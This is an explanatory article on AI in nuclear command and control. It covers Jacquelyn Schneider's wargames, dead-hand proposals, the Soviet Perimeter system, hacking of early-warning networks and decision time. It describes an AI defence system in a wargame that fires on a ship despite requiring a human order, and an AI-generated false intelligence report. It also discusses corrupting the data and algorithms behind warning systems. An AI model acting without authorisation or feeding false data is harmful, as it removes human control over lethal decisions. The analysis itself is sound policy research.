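# Jacquelyn Schneider on AI in nuclear command and control and human launch authority

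## Who is Jacquelyn Schneider, and where could AI enter nuclear command and control?

Jacquelyn Schneider is a scholar of international security who studies how people use new military technology in crises. She is the Hargrove Hoover Fellow at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, and directs its Wargaming and Crisis Simulation Initiative, according to the Texas National Security Review's 2026 podcast *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability*. Much of her research concerns nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, sensors, computers and links that warn of an attack, inform leaders and carry launch orders. In the United States, the president alone holds launch authority, the legal and practical power to order the use of nuclear weapons. The US military is now replacing NC3's analogue equipment with digital systems and must decide how much artificial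 intelligence to build into them.

### Schneider's work

Schneider's first job was as a lieutenant in South Korea in the early 2000s, watching for a North Korean attack. She later earned a doctorate at George Washington University and was a senior adviser to the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress set up to develop a national cyber strategy. Her book with Julia Macdonald, *The Hand Behind Unmanned* (2025), is about the origins of the American military's autonomous arsenal.

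Her main research tool is the wargame. In an interview with the Hoover Institution, she defined a wargame, as she had in work published with Erik Lin-Greenberg and Reid Pauly, as having human players, rules, consequences and an immersive scenario. Most Pentagon games run once, or once a year. Schneider runs the same game for two or three years with different groups of players so she can distinguish lasting patterns from the quirks of one session. One series put 580 players into a crisis involving cyber vulnerabilities in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). She used another, with more than 200 players, to study how the structure of early-warning networks affects stability.

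A wargame's result can depend on who plays. NATO players were wary of counterforce, meaning attacks on an enemy's nuclear forces, but military officers in South America were quicker to try it in the same game. Schneider guesses that this was because the South American officers had not spent fifty years hearing about nuclear stability.

Her most recent game series is about AI in a crisis between the United States and China. Players get a new AI-enabled weapon and decide how to use it, and then something goes wrong with it. About 300 people had taken part by the time of the interview. So far, players don't trust the AI and hedge their use of it. They want some human oversight, even where it makes the system less effective, but they don't want a human working without any machine help. Schneider also had large language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text) play the game, and they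 also mostly chose some human control. These results are preliminary, and the game concerns a weapon in a crisis rather than a nuclear launch, so they are at best indirect evidence about what a president would do with only minutes to decide.

### From a warning to a launch

A president's decision to launch would come late in a long chain of events. In *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, Hays (2026) followed that chain through a hypothetical first strike on the United States.

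The first warning of a missile attack would probably come from infrared satellites, which detect the heat of the rockets. Radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain would then search for the missiles themselves. The system relies on independent kinds of sensor so that a fault in one is not mistaken for an attack. Schneider sees real value in machine learning that could merge the data from these sensors as they arrive. People find it hard to combine photographs, radio signals and environmental readings because each has a different kind of uncertainty.

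Officers then assess the sensor data in a series of conference calls, run from the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, which bring in more senior people as the evidence gets stronger. Software could estimate the likelihood that an alarm comes from a missile, a decoy, an atmospheric effect or a hacker. Sheena Chestnut Greitens, one of the podcast's hosts, imagined a panel that showed the odds of an incoming missile alongside the odds of a bear climbing the fence. She was referring to a Cold War alarm, described in Scott Sagan's book on nuclear accidents, in which the intruder seems to have been a bear.

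If the attack looks real, the president has to choose a response. A military aide who is always nearby carries the "football", a briefcase with war plans and secure communications. The president can pick a strike that planners prepared long ago or one that US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, has adapted to the crisis. Civilian and military advisers advise the president on the choice. At this point, an AI adviser could draft the options, forecast the enemy's reply, or recommend a response.

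To order a nuclear launch, the president proves his identity with codes from a card called the "biscuit". The Pentagon command center and Strategic Command turn the order into a short encrypted message and send it over several channels at once, including very-low-frequency radio that reaches submerged submarines. AI could help route messages around jammed or broken links without having any part in the decision to launch.

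In the last step, crews check the message against sealed codes, and two people must act to launch a weapon. Missiles cannot be recalled after launch, though bombers can. Under full automation, a machine would give the launch order or carry it out without a person deciding.

### Why the uses need separate arguments

Debate about AI and nuclear weapons often treats all of these uses as one. Herbert Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) reports a chatbot search that found several hundred publications since 2022, in which the prevailing view was negative. Lin left out articles by the US military or about its views, so the result is not a poll of expert opinion. It also doesn't show which uses of AI people object to.

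A model that sorts sensor data can be wrong and still do no harm, provided a separate sensor and a sceptical officer stand between it and the president. It might even help, since, as Hays argues, clearer warning would let more people confer for longer. A model that recommends a response is closer to the decision, and the worry there is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, which gets worse under stress and time pressure. With automatic launch, nobody is left to catch a mistake, so the case for it has to rest on keeping retaliation certain even if a first strike kills the leadership.

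That fear drove the Soviet Union to build Perimeter in the 1980s. Perimeter is the best-known example of a "dead hand", a system that orders or enables retaliation if leaders are dead or cut off. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), it could act when conditions such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership occurred together. It was only semi-automatic, because a few officers in a deep bunker still had to launch the rockets that would transmit orders to the missile silos.

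A nuclear system has a human in the loop if no weapon can launch unless a person decides to use it. The term doesn't specify which person decides or how much that person knows. Perimeter had humans in the loop by this definition, though they were not the country's leaders. Predelegation also moves the decision down the chain of command, because a leader gives lower commanders permission in advance to launch under stated conditions. Britain has a closely related practice, the "letters of last resort", in which the prime minister tells submarine captains what to do if they lose all communications. Hays found no public evidence that American submarines carry anything similar.

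In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan (2025) regards automated launch as the gravest risk, but one that governments understand and can fairly easily rule out. AI outside the nuclear system is harder to deal with. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, and far more ordinary sensors and networks feed into them or could. Shanahan is troubled that if an analyst uses a language model to help write an assessment that later shapes a nuclear option, the president may never learn that AI was involved. He wants officials to disclose any such use. He also judged the models of 2025 too brittle for this kind of analysis. That judgment may soon be out of date, but the case for disclosure would still apply to a much better model.

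It is unclear how far this has gone. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. Yet six months earlier Gen. Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, had told the Senate that his command would use AI to speed up human decisions, and he spoke of adopting it into the "nuclear systems architecture". The two statements are consistent only if "directly" is meant narrowly, perhaps to exclude decision aids.

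### How many minutes?

Decision time is the period between a warning of attack and the last moment a leader can respond before impact. Hays puts the warning of an intercontinental attack at 15 to 30 minutes. Missiles launched from submarines near the coast leave much less than 15 minutes. The National Security Archive notes that American radars for detecting these missiles gave three to seven minutes of warning in the late 1960s.

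A president doesn't get all of that time. Officers need some of it to confirm the attack and set up the calls, and some to send the order and get missiles out of their silos. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, estimated that Carter would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA and the Pentagon, retold Brzezinski's account in a 1996 memoir.

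At three in the morning Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, woke him with news that the Soviet Union had launched about 250 missiles. Brzezinski told Odom to call back with confirmation and to check that the bombers were taking off. Odom called back and said the number was 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. One minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected no launches. In Gates's version, someone had put exercise tapes into the computer.

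The date is less certain than most retellings suggest. The Archive gives 9 November 1979, and the detail about exercise tapes fits that date, because test software set off the alarm that day. Investigators blamed the false alarms of June 1980 on a failed 46-cent chip. But a later National Security Archive posting quotes Odom on an "eerie" warning call he had monitored during the night of 3 June 1980, which would fit the story's phone call at three in the morning. The missile counts don't settle the date. The same posting gives 1,400 for November, while the false messages in June showed 2 and then 200. Gates was writing years later and at second hand, and he or Brzezinski may have combined two alarms.

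Whatever the date, the story counts against the idea that a human in the loop is protection enough. By Gates's account, Brzezinski was already convinced that the United States had to hit back when a report from independent sensors changed his mind, with about a minute to spare.

Odom had been through something similar on 3 October 1979. Records of the episode appear in the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). In a memo to Brzezinski that day, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (the SIOP was the American nuclear war plan), Odom (1979) wrote that one of three West Coast radars had indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine had fired a missile, which would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The rules called for the duty officer to bring Brzezinski and the defence secretary onto the line, but he held back because no second radar confirmed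 the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Meanwhile, Odom listened to NORAD, the US–Canadian command that watches for missiles, repeating "we have high confidence in the system", and wondered what to do with the four or five minutes that remained.

### What worries Schneider

One of Schneider's main concerns is this kind of confidence in a launch that never happened, which she calls misplaced certainty. She learned international relations from Charles Glaser, a realist, and realists tend to think that uncertainty between states leads to war, so she expected confusion about cyberattacks to push her players towards escalation. Instead, it made them anxious and slowed them down. Players with their own cyber weapons, however, often became more sure of themselves. She suspects that AI will have the same effect, because developers have built chatbots that flatter their users and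 make them feel confident in the answers.

She also worries about manipulated data, and illustrates the risk with a story from her time in South Korea. The first time she saw a track moving south on her screen, she was ready to call the general. A more experienced colleague told her that only a few sensors were working at that hour and that they tended to fail in known ways, so she could doubt one part of the data and still trust the rest. With so many sensors today, she says, she would have to believe everything or nothing. An enemy who tampered with the data, or with the algorithm that sorts it, could exploit either reaction.

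Her 2026 article on networks also discusses entanglement, the use of the same satellites and links for nuclear and conventional missions. A country could attack what it thinks is a conventional target and lead its enemy to believe that a nuclear strike is coming. But Schneider does not oppose AI in early warning. She told the podcast that more sensors, and machine learning to interpret their data, give a better picture of where nuclear weapons are and whether anyone has launched one.

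These views rest on different kinds of evidence. Schneider's academic papers report her wargames, and she published the design and data for the 580-player series so that others could repeat the work. Some of what she says about AI in interviews and podcasts is still conjecture. When she linked AI's confident manner to the danger of cyber deception, she told the hosts that the idea was not in her article and would have to be "like the next paper".

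## Why might leaders in a crisis automate nuclear launch?

Schneider's evidence that leaders might hand over a launch decision comes from a wargame that did not involve AI. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) studied what a government would do in a nuclear crisis if it could hack the enemy's NC3, or if the enemy could hack the government's NC3. Most scholars expected the second case to be the dangerous one, because a state that fears losing control of its weapons has a reason to fire them first. The researchers tested that idea against two others: that uncertainty might make leaders cautious, and that the danger might come from leaders who were too sure of their own cyber weapons.

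### The International Crisis Wargame

The 580 players formed 115 teams of four to six people and played between May 2018 and May 2020, in places including the US Naval War College, Norway, Argentina and MIT, and finally online. Each team acted as the cabinet of a country called Our State. Its neighbour, Other State, had equal conventional and nuclear forces.

In the first scenario, Other State stirred up a revolt in a border region, sent in security forces, and announced that it would defend its gains by any means, including nuclear weapons. In the second, Other State invaded Our State and mobilised its nuclear forces, and players learned that it was considering a nuclear first strike. For each scenario, the team wrote a plan and the players answered a survey. Both scenarios together took about three hours.

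The researchers randomly assigned teams to four conditions. Some teams had an "exploit", a way to hack Other State's NC3, some had a "vulnerability", which let Other State hack theirs, some had both, and some had neither. Either hack had a high probability of success and would stop the victim from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Vulnerable teams also learned that it was unclear how to fix the flaw. Schneider and colleagues concede that a real attack is unlikely to work this well unless the victim's network is highly centralised and has few backups. They deliberately chose a worst case so that, if hacking made no difference, they could rule it out as a major influence.

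### Who used nuclear weapons?

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 9% did, and all of them had the exploit.

| Could hack the enemy | Enemy could hack them | Nuclear alert, scenario 1 | Nuclear use, scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 38% of 30 teams | 11% of 26 teams |
| Yes | No | 41% of 27 teams | 21% of 24 teams |
| No | Yes | 28% of 30 teams | None of 23 teams |
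| No | No | 28% of 28 teams | None of 24 teams |

These percentages work out to about five teams with only the exploit and three with both. The eight-to-zero split between teams with and without the exploit is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between five and three easily could be. Most players did not want to use nuclear weapons at all. One player acting as head of state reported that their teammates had overruled and impeached them for wanting to use the arsenal.

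Vulnerability mostly led to restraint. Among players whose teams had only the vulnerability, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second believed it had made them more cautious about nuclear weapons. No team's plan linked nuclear use to a fear of hacking. Some players, however, held back because they doubted their weapons would work rather than on principle.

The exploit had the opposite effect. In the second scenario, 82% of teams with only the exploit used it, as did 92% of those that were also vulnerable. Almost 90% of teams with the exploit put their nuclear forces on alert. Of the 43 teams whose written plans discussed counterforce, 39 included a cyberattack on NC3, and 19 of those combined it with attacks by other means. One team planned to hack Other State's NC3, destroy its nuclear weapons with conventional strikes, and then retake the lost territory. Such a plan could lead to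 inadvertent nuclear use, which neither side intended when the conventional war began.

Schneider and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, because the instructions hedged about the exploit and the vulnerability in almost the same words. But the instructions also told players that the exploit would probably work, so some of their confidence was reasonable. The teams without an exploit provide better evidence of overconfidence. In the second scenario, just over 30% of them planned a cyberattack on Other State's NC3, although nobody had told them they had a weapon that could do it.

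### From a hacked network to a dead hand

Less reassuringly, the researchers also report that many teams tried to get around the vulnerability by predelegating or automating launch authority.

One of these teams, which played online in May 2020, had the vulnerability but no exploit, and its country was under invasion. It planned to "emphasize dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces" and to make clear that a first strike would get the attackers killed as well. The team's plan doesn't include all of its reasoning, but most of it can be inferred from the situation. If Other State believes that a hack will prevent retaliation, a first strike looks safe. Our State can't repair the flaw because it doesn't know where the flaw is, but it can arrange for its forces to retaliate without a fresh order from the capital and tell Other State so. Other State then gains nothing by cutting the link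 between the capital and the forces, and the threat of retaliation is credible again.

Dead hand orders remove the doubt about whether a launch order will get through, but they leave the forces or the machine to determine whether an attack has happened, at a time when leaders may be out of contact and the enemy may be inside the network. If the sensors fail, or the enemy feeds them false data, leaders may be unable to call off the launch. The original flaw also remains, and may affect whatever carries out the orders. Schneider and colleagues describe players who choose this option as replacing uncertainty with "a (perhaps misplaced) certainty in autonomous nuclear launch decisions".

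A team at the Naval War College in November 2018 took a bigger risk in the milder first scenario. It authorized lower commanders to retaliate for a nuclear attack or for a successful attack on NC3 alone, and planned to inform Other State. Under that rule, a hack that killed nobody could start a nuclear war. A commander could also mistake an ordinary breakdown for a hack and launch, which would be accidental use, meaning use caused by a technical or human failure.

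### How many teams wanted a machine to decide?

It is hard to tell whether vulnerability encourages leaders to automate nuclear launch, because the claim rests on what players wrote and lacks the support that random assignment gives to the findings on nuclear use. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* counts the plans that discussed counterforce but not those that discussed automation, so there is no way to compare vulnerable teams with the rest. The plans may also understate how often players discussed automation. The response form had sixteen boxes to tick, from diplomacy to nuclear attack, but none for automation or predelegation, so a team had to think of the idea and write it in.

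It's also unclear how many of these players were thinking of machines. None of the article's quotations about automation mentions a computer or an algorithm. "Dead hand orders" could be sealed instructions to human officers, like Britain's letters of last resort. Another team wanted to protect its NC3 by taking it to "an autonomous level", which may have meant letting each base act alone. One player wrote that the vulnerability had encouraged "devolution and autonomy of nuclear command" and, in the same answer, a return to analogue equipment, which is close to the opposite of handing command to AI.

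Schneider has described the players' wishes in stronger terms. Andersen reported in *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, a 2023 Atlantic article, that she was most unsettled by how regularly players wanted to automate launch completely and let algorithms decide when to retaliate. "There is a wishful thinking about this technology," she told him. She worried that leaders would turn to AI to reduce their uncertainty without understanding how uncertain the algorithms themselves are. She may well have heard discussions that never reached the written plans, but readers can't check her account against the published results. Andersen also noted that players rarely explained how the automation would work, or whether anyone could set it up before the crisis was over.

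The players were a much more mixed group than the former heads of state, foreign ministers and senior NATO officers he described, though some were people of that kind. While 56% were professionals with at least fifteen years' experience, 18% were students or at entry level, and only 16% said they had nuclear expertise. The article doesn't break down the calls for automation by experience, so they may have come from former ministers, graduate students, or both.

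Andersen ended with his own proposal for a global agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control forever. In their article, Schneider and her colleagues recommended networks with fewer central hubs and more alternative routes, so that an attacker would be less sure of disabling them. They also wanted governments to discuss the dangers of automation and predelegation more directly.

The game had no live opponent, so no team saw how Other State would react to the team's dead hand or had to deal with a false alarm. The Hoover Institution has since ended data collection, and the published sessions all took place before ChatGPT was released. Players who have used chatbots might trust a machine more or less than those players did. Players in Schneider's newer series have so far distrusted AI, which is weak evidence against the fear of wishful thinking.

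### The case for an American dead hand

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, proposed automation because of a different fear. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), they argued that new weapons were shrinking decision time so far that the president might soon be unable to respond at all. They had in mind stealthy cruise missiles, and hypersonic missiles that might hit their targets six minutes after launch. An attack could destroy the NC3 system before anyone used it to order retaliation. They proposed that the president choose in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. An AI system would then detect the attack, pick the matching response and direct the launch.

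Lowther and McGiffin were more tentative than their title. They presented AI as one of four options and said their main concern was not which one America picked. America could instead build forces able to survive a surprise attack, for example by putting missiles on roads and railways. It could adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence showed an attack was coming. Or it could place missiles close to its adversaries, so that they would face the same time pressure and have a reason to negotiate. Lowther and McGiffin also admitted that AI was "no panacea" and that it couldn't learn nuclear war by repetition, as a program learns the board game Go.

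Critics attacked the proposal at once. Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said that nuclear command and control was the one area where he would pause. An essay from CSIS, a Washington think tank, conceded that the two men might be right about decision time, but rejected their remedy because an AI system could set off a catastrophic mistake. Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, replied that such critics held machines to a standard that people don't meet. He wrote that stress, bias and groupthink lead people into errors, that layers of checks have prevented disaster, and that an AI system would need such layers too.

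Lowther and McGiffin returned to the idea in War on the Rocks in March 2024, and Lowther restated it in an interview the next year. In *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*, a Politico article, Hirsh (2025) quoted him on how unprepared presidents are. Lowther said that no president since Reagan has taken part in a nuclear wargame, and that a president might first think seriously about nuclear weapons with five minutes left to decide. He wants presidents to work through scenarios in advance and have their answers programmed into a system that would carry them out if it lost contact with the president. The rehearsals would be useful even without such a system, and nothing in Schneider's findings counts against them.

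The 2019 and 2025 proposals have different triggers, which affects how dangerous they are. The 2019 system would act on its own assessment of an incoming attack, so a false alarm could set it off. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported several American missile launches. An article in War on the Rocks recounts that the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, suspected a malfunction because the missiles were too few and the radars hadn't detected them. He correctly reported a fault. Software could make the same two checks, but only if a programmer had thought to include them.

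A system that waited for nuclear explosions and a loss of contact would not have reacted to Petrov's alarm. It might make a crisis safer, since a president who is sure that retaliation would follow an attack has less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. But it would not save missiles in their silos, and it would depend on whatever forces and communications survived the attack.

Schneider's wargame supports part of Lowther and McGiffin's worry. Teams that thought they could disable the enemy's NC3 planned the boldest attacks, so an American system that looks easy to disable could tempt an attacker. But the game can't show whether a dead hand is the right solution. Players had hours to talk and no missiles in the air, so the game provides little evidence about a six-minute decision. It also didn't compare human mistakes with machine mistakes, and Lowther's reply to his critics depends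 on that comparison. Schneider and colleagues rely on earlier research when they warn that automation raises the risk of accidental use.

### Perimeter as a precedent

Lowther told Hirsh that Russia's Perimeter already works the way he proposes. Accounts of Perimeter disagree on the most important point, whether a person takes the last step before launch. Andersen described a machine that would launch all the remaining Soviet missiles by itself. Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, political scientists who study military technology, and the National Security Archive say the last step was left to a person. Schwartz and Horowitz add in *Delegating Destruction* (2026) that the system used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion, and that the system itself transferred launch authority to an official in a bunker.

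If they are right, Perimeter was a form of predelegation activated by sensors, and the American proposals modelled on it go further. Lowther and McGiffin acknowledged a difference in 2019, when they wrote that their system would choose the response itself. Perimeter may still be in service. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was on combat duty, and Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, told Hirsh that he believed it was operational.

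### Would an automated threat be more believable?

Several of Schneider's teams wanted Other State to know about their dead hand because they expected the news to deter it. Her game couldn't show whether they were right, but Schwartz and Horowitz have tested something close to it. They start from an old problem in nuclear strategy, which is that a threat to attack another nuclear power is hard to believe because carrying it out would probably be suicidal. That danger wouldn't stop a computer from launching unless someone programmed it to take the danger into account. Giving a computer the decision can therefore make the threat more believable, much as throwing the steering wheel out of the car does in a game of chicken.

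In their experiments, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against its forces there. Some respondents read that Vladimir Putin would decide whether to launch, while others read that an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's sensors detected a NATO attack. Among 800 British citizens surveyed in 2023, automation raised the average estimate of the chance of a Russian launch by 12.3 percentage points. The share who strongly opposed a NATO attack rose from 10.9% to 20%.

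The researchers then put both versions of the threat to 117 British members of parliament. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, report that the MPs were nine points more likely to support backing down when the threat was automated. Yet on average they didn't find the automated threat more believable, which fits poorly with the theory that people back down because they believe the threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, which made some of them more careful.

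The scenario also spared Russia from having to prove that its automated system was switched on, because British and American intelligence agencies confirmed it. A real government would struggle to prove this without revealing how the system worked, and it would have a reason to bluff. A team in Schneider's game that invented a dead hand halfway through a crisis would have had the same problem.

Even so, the experiments are evidence against part of Schneider's criticism, because they show that players had some basis for expecting an automated threat to impress the enemy. Her worry about accidents still stands. The leader may be unable to stop an automated launch, even if the alarm is false, and this makes the threat both convincing and dangerous. In the experiments, it was also the invader who gained from automation. Schwartz and Horowitz advise NATO countries not to build such systems, and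 suggest that nuclear states make their retaliatory forces harder to destroy, so that they have less reason to fear a first strike.

That is close to the first of Lowther and McGiffin's four options, and to the sturdier networks that Schneider and her co-authors want. Lowther and McGiffin objected that it would radically change a modernisation plan that already cost $494 billion over ten years, and that the country would have to accept many deaths before it responded. Missiles that survive an attack also need someone with the authority to fire them, so governments would still have to settle who could order a launch if the president were dead.

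## How could AI change early warning and the time leaders have to decide?

In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026), Schneider argues that the danger of a cyberattack on nuclear forces depends less on the flaw a hacker finds than on the structure of the network around it. The article is mostly about hacking, but it also discusses AI, because machine learning lets a military combine data from many sensors at once.

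### Many sensors and a few hubs

Schneider draws on percolation theory, the study of how much of a network can disappear before the rest stops working. A node is any point in the network, such as a satellite, a submarine or a command post, and a hub is a node with many links to others. The internet can lose an enormous number of nodes at random and keep working, but a network that sends everything through a few hubs can collapse after losing one or two of them. Hubs matter even more because attackers don't pick their targets at random.

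For most of the nuclear age, warning of a missile launch came from a few satellites that did little else. Destroying them would have badly weakened a country's early warning, and the Soviet Union had anti-satellite weapons. But as Schneider told the Texas National Security Review podcast, everyone knew what the satellites were for and therefore knew that attacking them would be highly escalatory.

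Early-warning data now come from sensors in space, on the surface and underwater, some of which also track shipping or the weather. A hacker would need separate ways into many kinds of sensor to blind this network. Software can discard a reading that conflicts with the other sensors' readings, and machine learning can keep the overall picture usable when some sensors stop reporting. Schneider calls this "graceful degradation" because warning gets worse gradually instead of failing all at once.

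But Schneider thinks the centres that combine and process all these data are a new weak point. An attacker who couldn't disable every sensor might be able to disable a few data centres. A government that feared this might put its forces on alert or predelegate launch authority. The centres also handle conventional intelligence, so an enemy in a conventional war would have good reason to attack them even if it had no interest in their nuclear mission.

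### Which networks lead to which kind of nuclear use?

Schneider sorts networks by whether they depend on a few large hubs and whether they serve both nuclear and conventional missions. She predicts a different danger for each combination.

| | A few large hubs, few paths between them | Many small nodes, many paths |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and conventional missions share the network | Highest chance of inadvertent use | Highest chance of accidental use |
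| Nuclear missions have their own network | Highest chance of deliberate use | Most resilient to cyberattack, but least efficient and most expensive |

Deliberate use means that a government chooses to use nuclear weapons as part of its strategy. Schneider expects it where a separate nuclear network has only a few hubs, because an attacker would know exactly what it was hitting and could be fairly sure of the effect. This fits her 2023 finding that players with a cyber weapon became overconfident. If the hubs also serve conventional forces, the main danger is inadvertent use, because the nuclear and conventional systems are entangled. A shared network with many small nodes has no such tempting target, but it can become so complicated that a fault or hack has unexpected effects.

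The table ranks dangers but gives no probabilities. Nobody can check it against real cases because, as Schneider points out, no cyber threat has ever led a state to use nuclear weapons. A whole country also doesn't fit into one cell because, in her account, modern sensors are numerous and shared, the centres that process their data are few and shared, and command posts are few by design.

Having more processing hubs can lower the risk of losing all the processed data. Suppose an enemy has a 10% chance of disabling any one hub (an invented figure, not Schneider's). With one hub, that is also the chance of losing all the data. With three hubs, each able to do the whole job, the enemy has to disable all three. If the attempts are independent, the chance of that is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

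Suppose all three hubs run the same software, and a flaw in it accounts for 8 percentage points of each hub's 10% risk. That flaw would open all three hubs at once, so adding two hubs cuts the chance of losing everything only from 10% to about 8%. Schneider warns about this kind of weakness when she tells governments to watch their supply chains and avoid relying on a single software or navigation system.

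Extra hubs can make things worse if the enemy wants to corrupt the data rather than cut the hubs off. With three independent hubs, the enemy has about a 27% chance of getting into at least one, which is enough to fake a warning if each hub accepts the others' results without checking them. If officers believe a warning only when two hubs agree, the chance of faking one falls to just under 3%.

### Why corrupted data worry Schneider most

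A hacker could shut down a processing centre by attacking its power supply or cooling. But most centres should have generators or other backups, so the outage would help only an enemy who was ready to strike immediately. Breaking into the encrypted radio, satellite and fibre-optic links is difficult and often requires physical access. Schneider thinks a hacker is more likely to leave the centre running and feed it false data. She considers the algorithms that sort the data especially vulnerable, because operators understand them less as they become more complex. She calls attacks on data the most likely and most dangerous kind, mainly because they could lead to accidental nuclear use.

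An officer on a modern network, unlike Schneider in South Korea, might have to believe everything or nothing. Believing nothing seems less dangerous, because the officer would probably hesitate. Uncertainty slowed down the players in Schneider's wargames, and she acknowledges in the article that people have so far been very cautious about nuclear false alarms. Disbelief is more likely to end in a launch in a sequence she describes, where a government that fears hacking has already put its forces on alert and let lower commanders decide.

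An officer who believes false data is a more direct danger. The confident wording of AI output could make a hacker's deception more convincing, leading to the misplaced certainty that Schneider warned of on the podcast.

A false report caused something similar in the spring of 2026, without any hacker. During the war with Iran, the US military circulated an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported this for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing unnamed sources. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, writes that an analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a large language model to generate the report, and that the military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. Biddle also writes that the incident could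 have led to human extinction, but a great deal would have had to go wrong between boarding a ship and a nuclear war. Still, a person had produced the report and other people acted on it, so human involvement was not enough to stop the error from spreading.

On the podcast, Schneider put more weight on deliberate escalation than she had in the article. She said it was the most likely route to war because history has very few examples of states escalating to war by accident or inadvertently. She had also become more convinced that networks are dangerous when they make an attacker sure of success. The two views are compatible if hackers corrupt data more often than they attack hubs but corrupted data rarely leads to war.

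### Does AI give leaders more time or less?

A missile's flight time limits how long a leader has to respond, and the defender's software can't extend it. But AI could shorten it by changing which weapon the attacker uses. Stephen Herzog, a nonproliferation scholar, described a hypothetical case to Keating (2026) for the Vox article *How AI could make wars go nuclear*. The United States tries to hit a Chinese target with a conventionally armed intercontinental missile, but the launch fails. An AI system then reassigns the strike to a submarine just off the Chinese coast. This makes military sense, but China would have much less time to work out whether it was under nuclear attack.

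AI could also speed up the conventional war that comes before any nuclear decision. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, compares this risk to the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to one another and the Dow Jones lost nearly 9% within minutes. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the experiments on automated nuclear threats, writes that a government that expects to lose very quickly might delegate launch authority in advance or adopt launch on warning, a policy of retaliating before the enemy's missiles land. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment told Keating that if AI helped the United States quickly win a war over Taiwan, China would be under pressure to use nuclear weapons right away. Horowitz also gives a counterargument, that nuclear war plans already allow for conventional defeat.

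Schneider's wargames on AI are about this faster conventional war. She told Keating that the game's technology had seemed futuristic when she began the series, but lately "felt a little bit less like science fiction". In autumn 2025, Keating joined political staffers and China specialists in a session where they played senior Chinese military leaders advising President Xi Jinping during a standoff over Taiwan. In the game, a naval commander asked to switch on an AI system that could coordinate the defences of every Chinese ship in the region and respond to an attack faster than any human. The system had reached 95% accuracy in tests but had never been used in combat.

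In the game, Keating's group switched the system on but required a human order before it could fire. The system malfunctioned and fired on an American ship anyway, killing several people on board. According to Keating, every group kept the human-in-the-loop setting, even as the crisis grew more dangerous. This suggests that time pressure alone may not persuade people to give up control. But the players were in a comfortable conference room, where waiting for a human order put no real lives at risk. The malfunction was also scripted, so it doesn't show how often such a system would fail.

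Military commanders mostly talk about faster advice. Gen. Cotton's plan to speed up human decisions with AI could mean that the president decides sooner, or that the staff finish sooner and leave the president more time. Supporters say that software can identify a threat faster than people can and give the president a list of options, according to Keating in the Lawfare podcast *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of AI, with Joshua Keating* (Anderson, Keating and Patja, 2026). If AI cut the officers' assessment from five minutes to two, for example, the president would gain three minutes. Those minutes could matter a lot, since the report that exposed the Brzezinski false alarm came with about a minute to spare.

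Horowitz agrees that faster detection could leave time for slower, more careful thought. But people also have to trust the software the right amount. He suggests that they often trust a new technology too much at first, then too little once it has disappointed them, and judge it more accurately as they gain experience. He cites an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people doing a monitoring task with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people without one. Those with the aid missed events it failed to flag, and they followed its advice even when other, fully reliable indicators contradicted it.

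Too little trust is also risky, because an officer might ignore software that has correctly identified a false alarm. Horowitz adds that slightly too much doubt could be useful in missile warning as a hedge against automation bias. He mainly recommends training and education, so that users know what an algorithm can and can't do.

Warning officers probably couldn't get enough experience to judge the software accurately. They could learn how often it raises a false alarm, but nobody has ever seen a large nuclear missile attack, so they couldn't learn how often it would miss one. The software's developers have the same problem, and Horowitz notes that they would have to train it on simulated attacks. If the military kept replacing the model with a better one, officers would also have to learn the new model's weaknesses each time.

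Saving minutes may not help if the president then has more to absorb. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Paul Slovic and Herbert Lin (2026) warn that existing AI could overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis, worsen their mental blind spots and speed up escalation. Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people judge risk, and Lin had already argued in a 2020 book chapter that fast, intuitive reactions may be the worst way to make nuclear decisions. A display showing the president whether radar confirms a satellite detection could save time, but a stream of forecasts and options could use up all the time that faster detection had saved.

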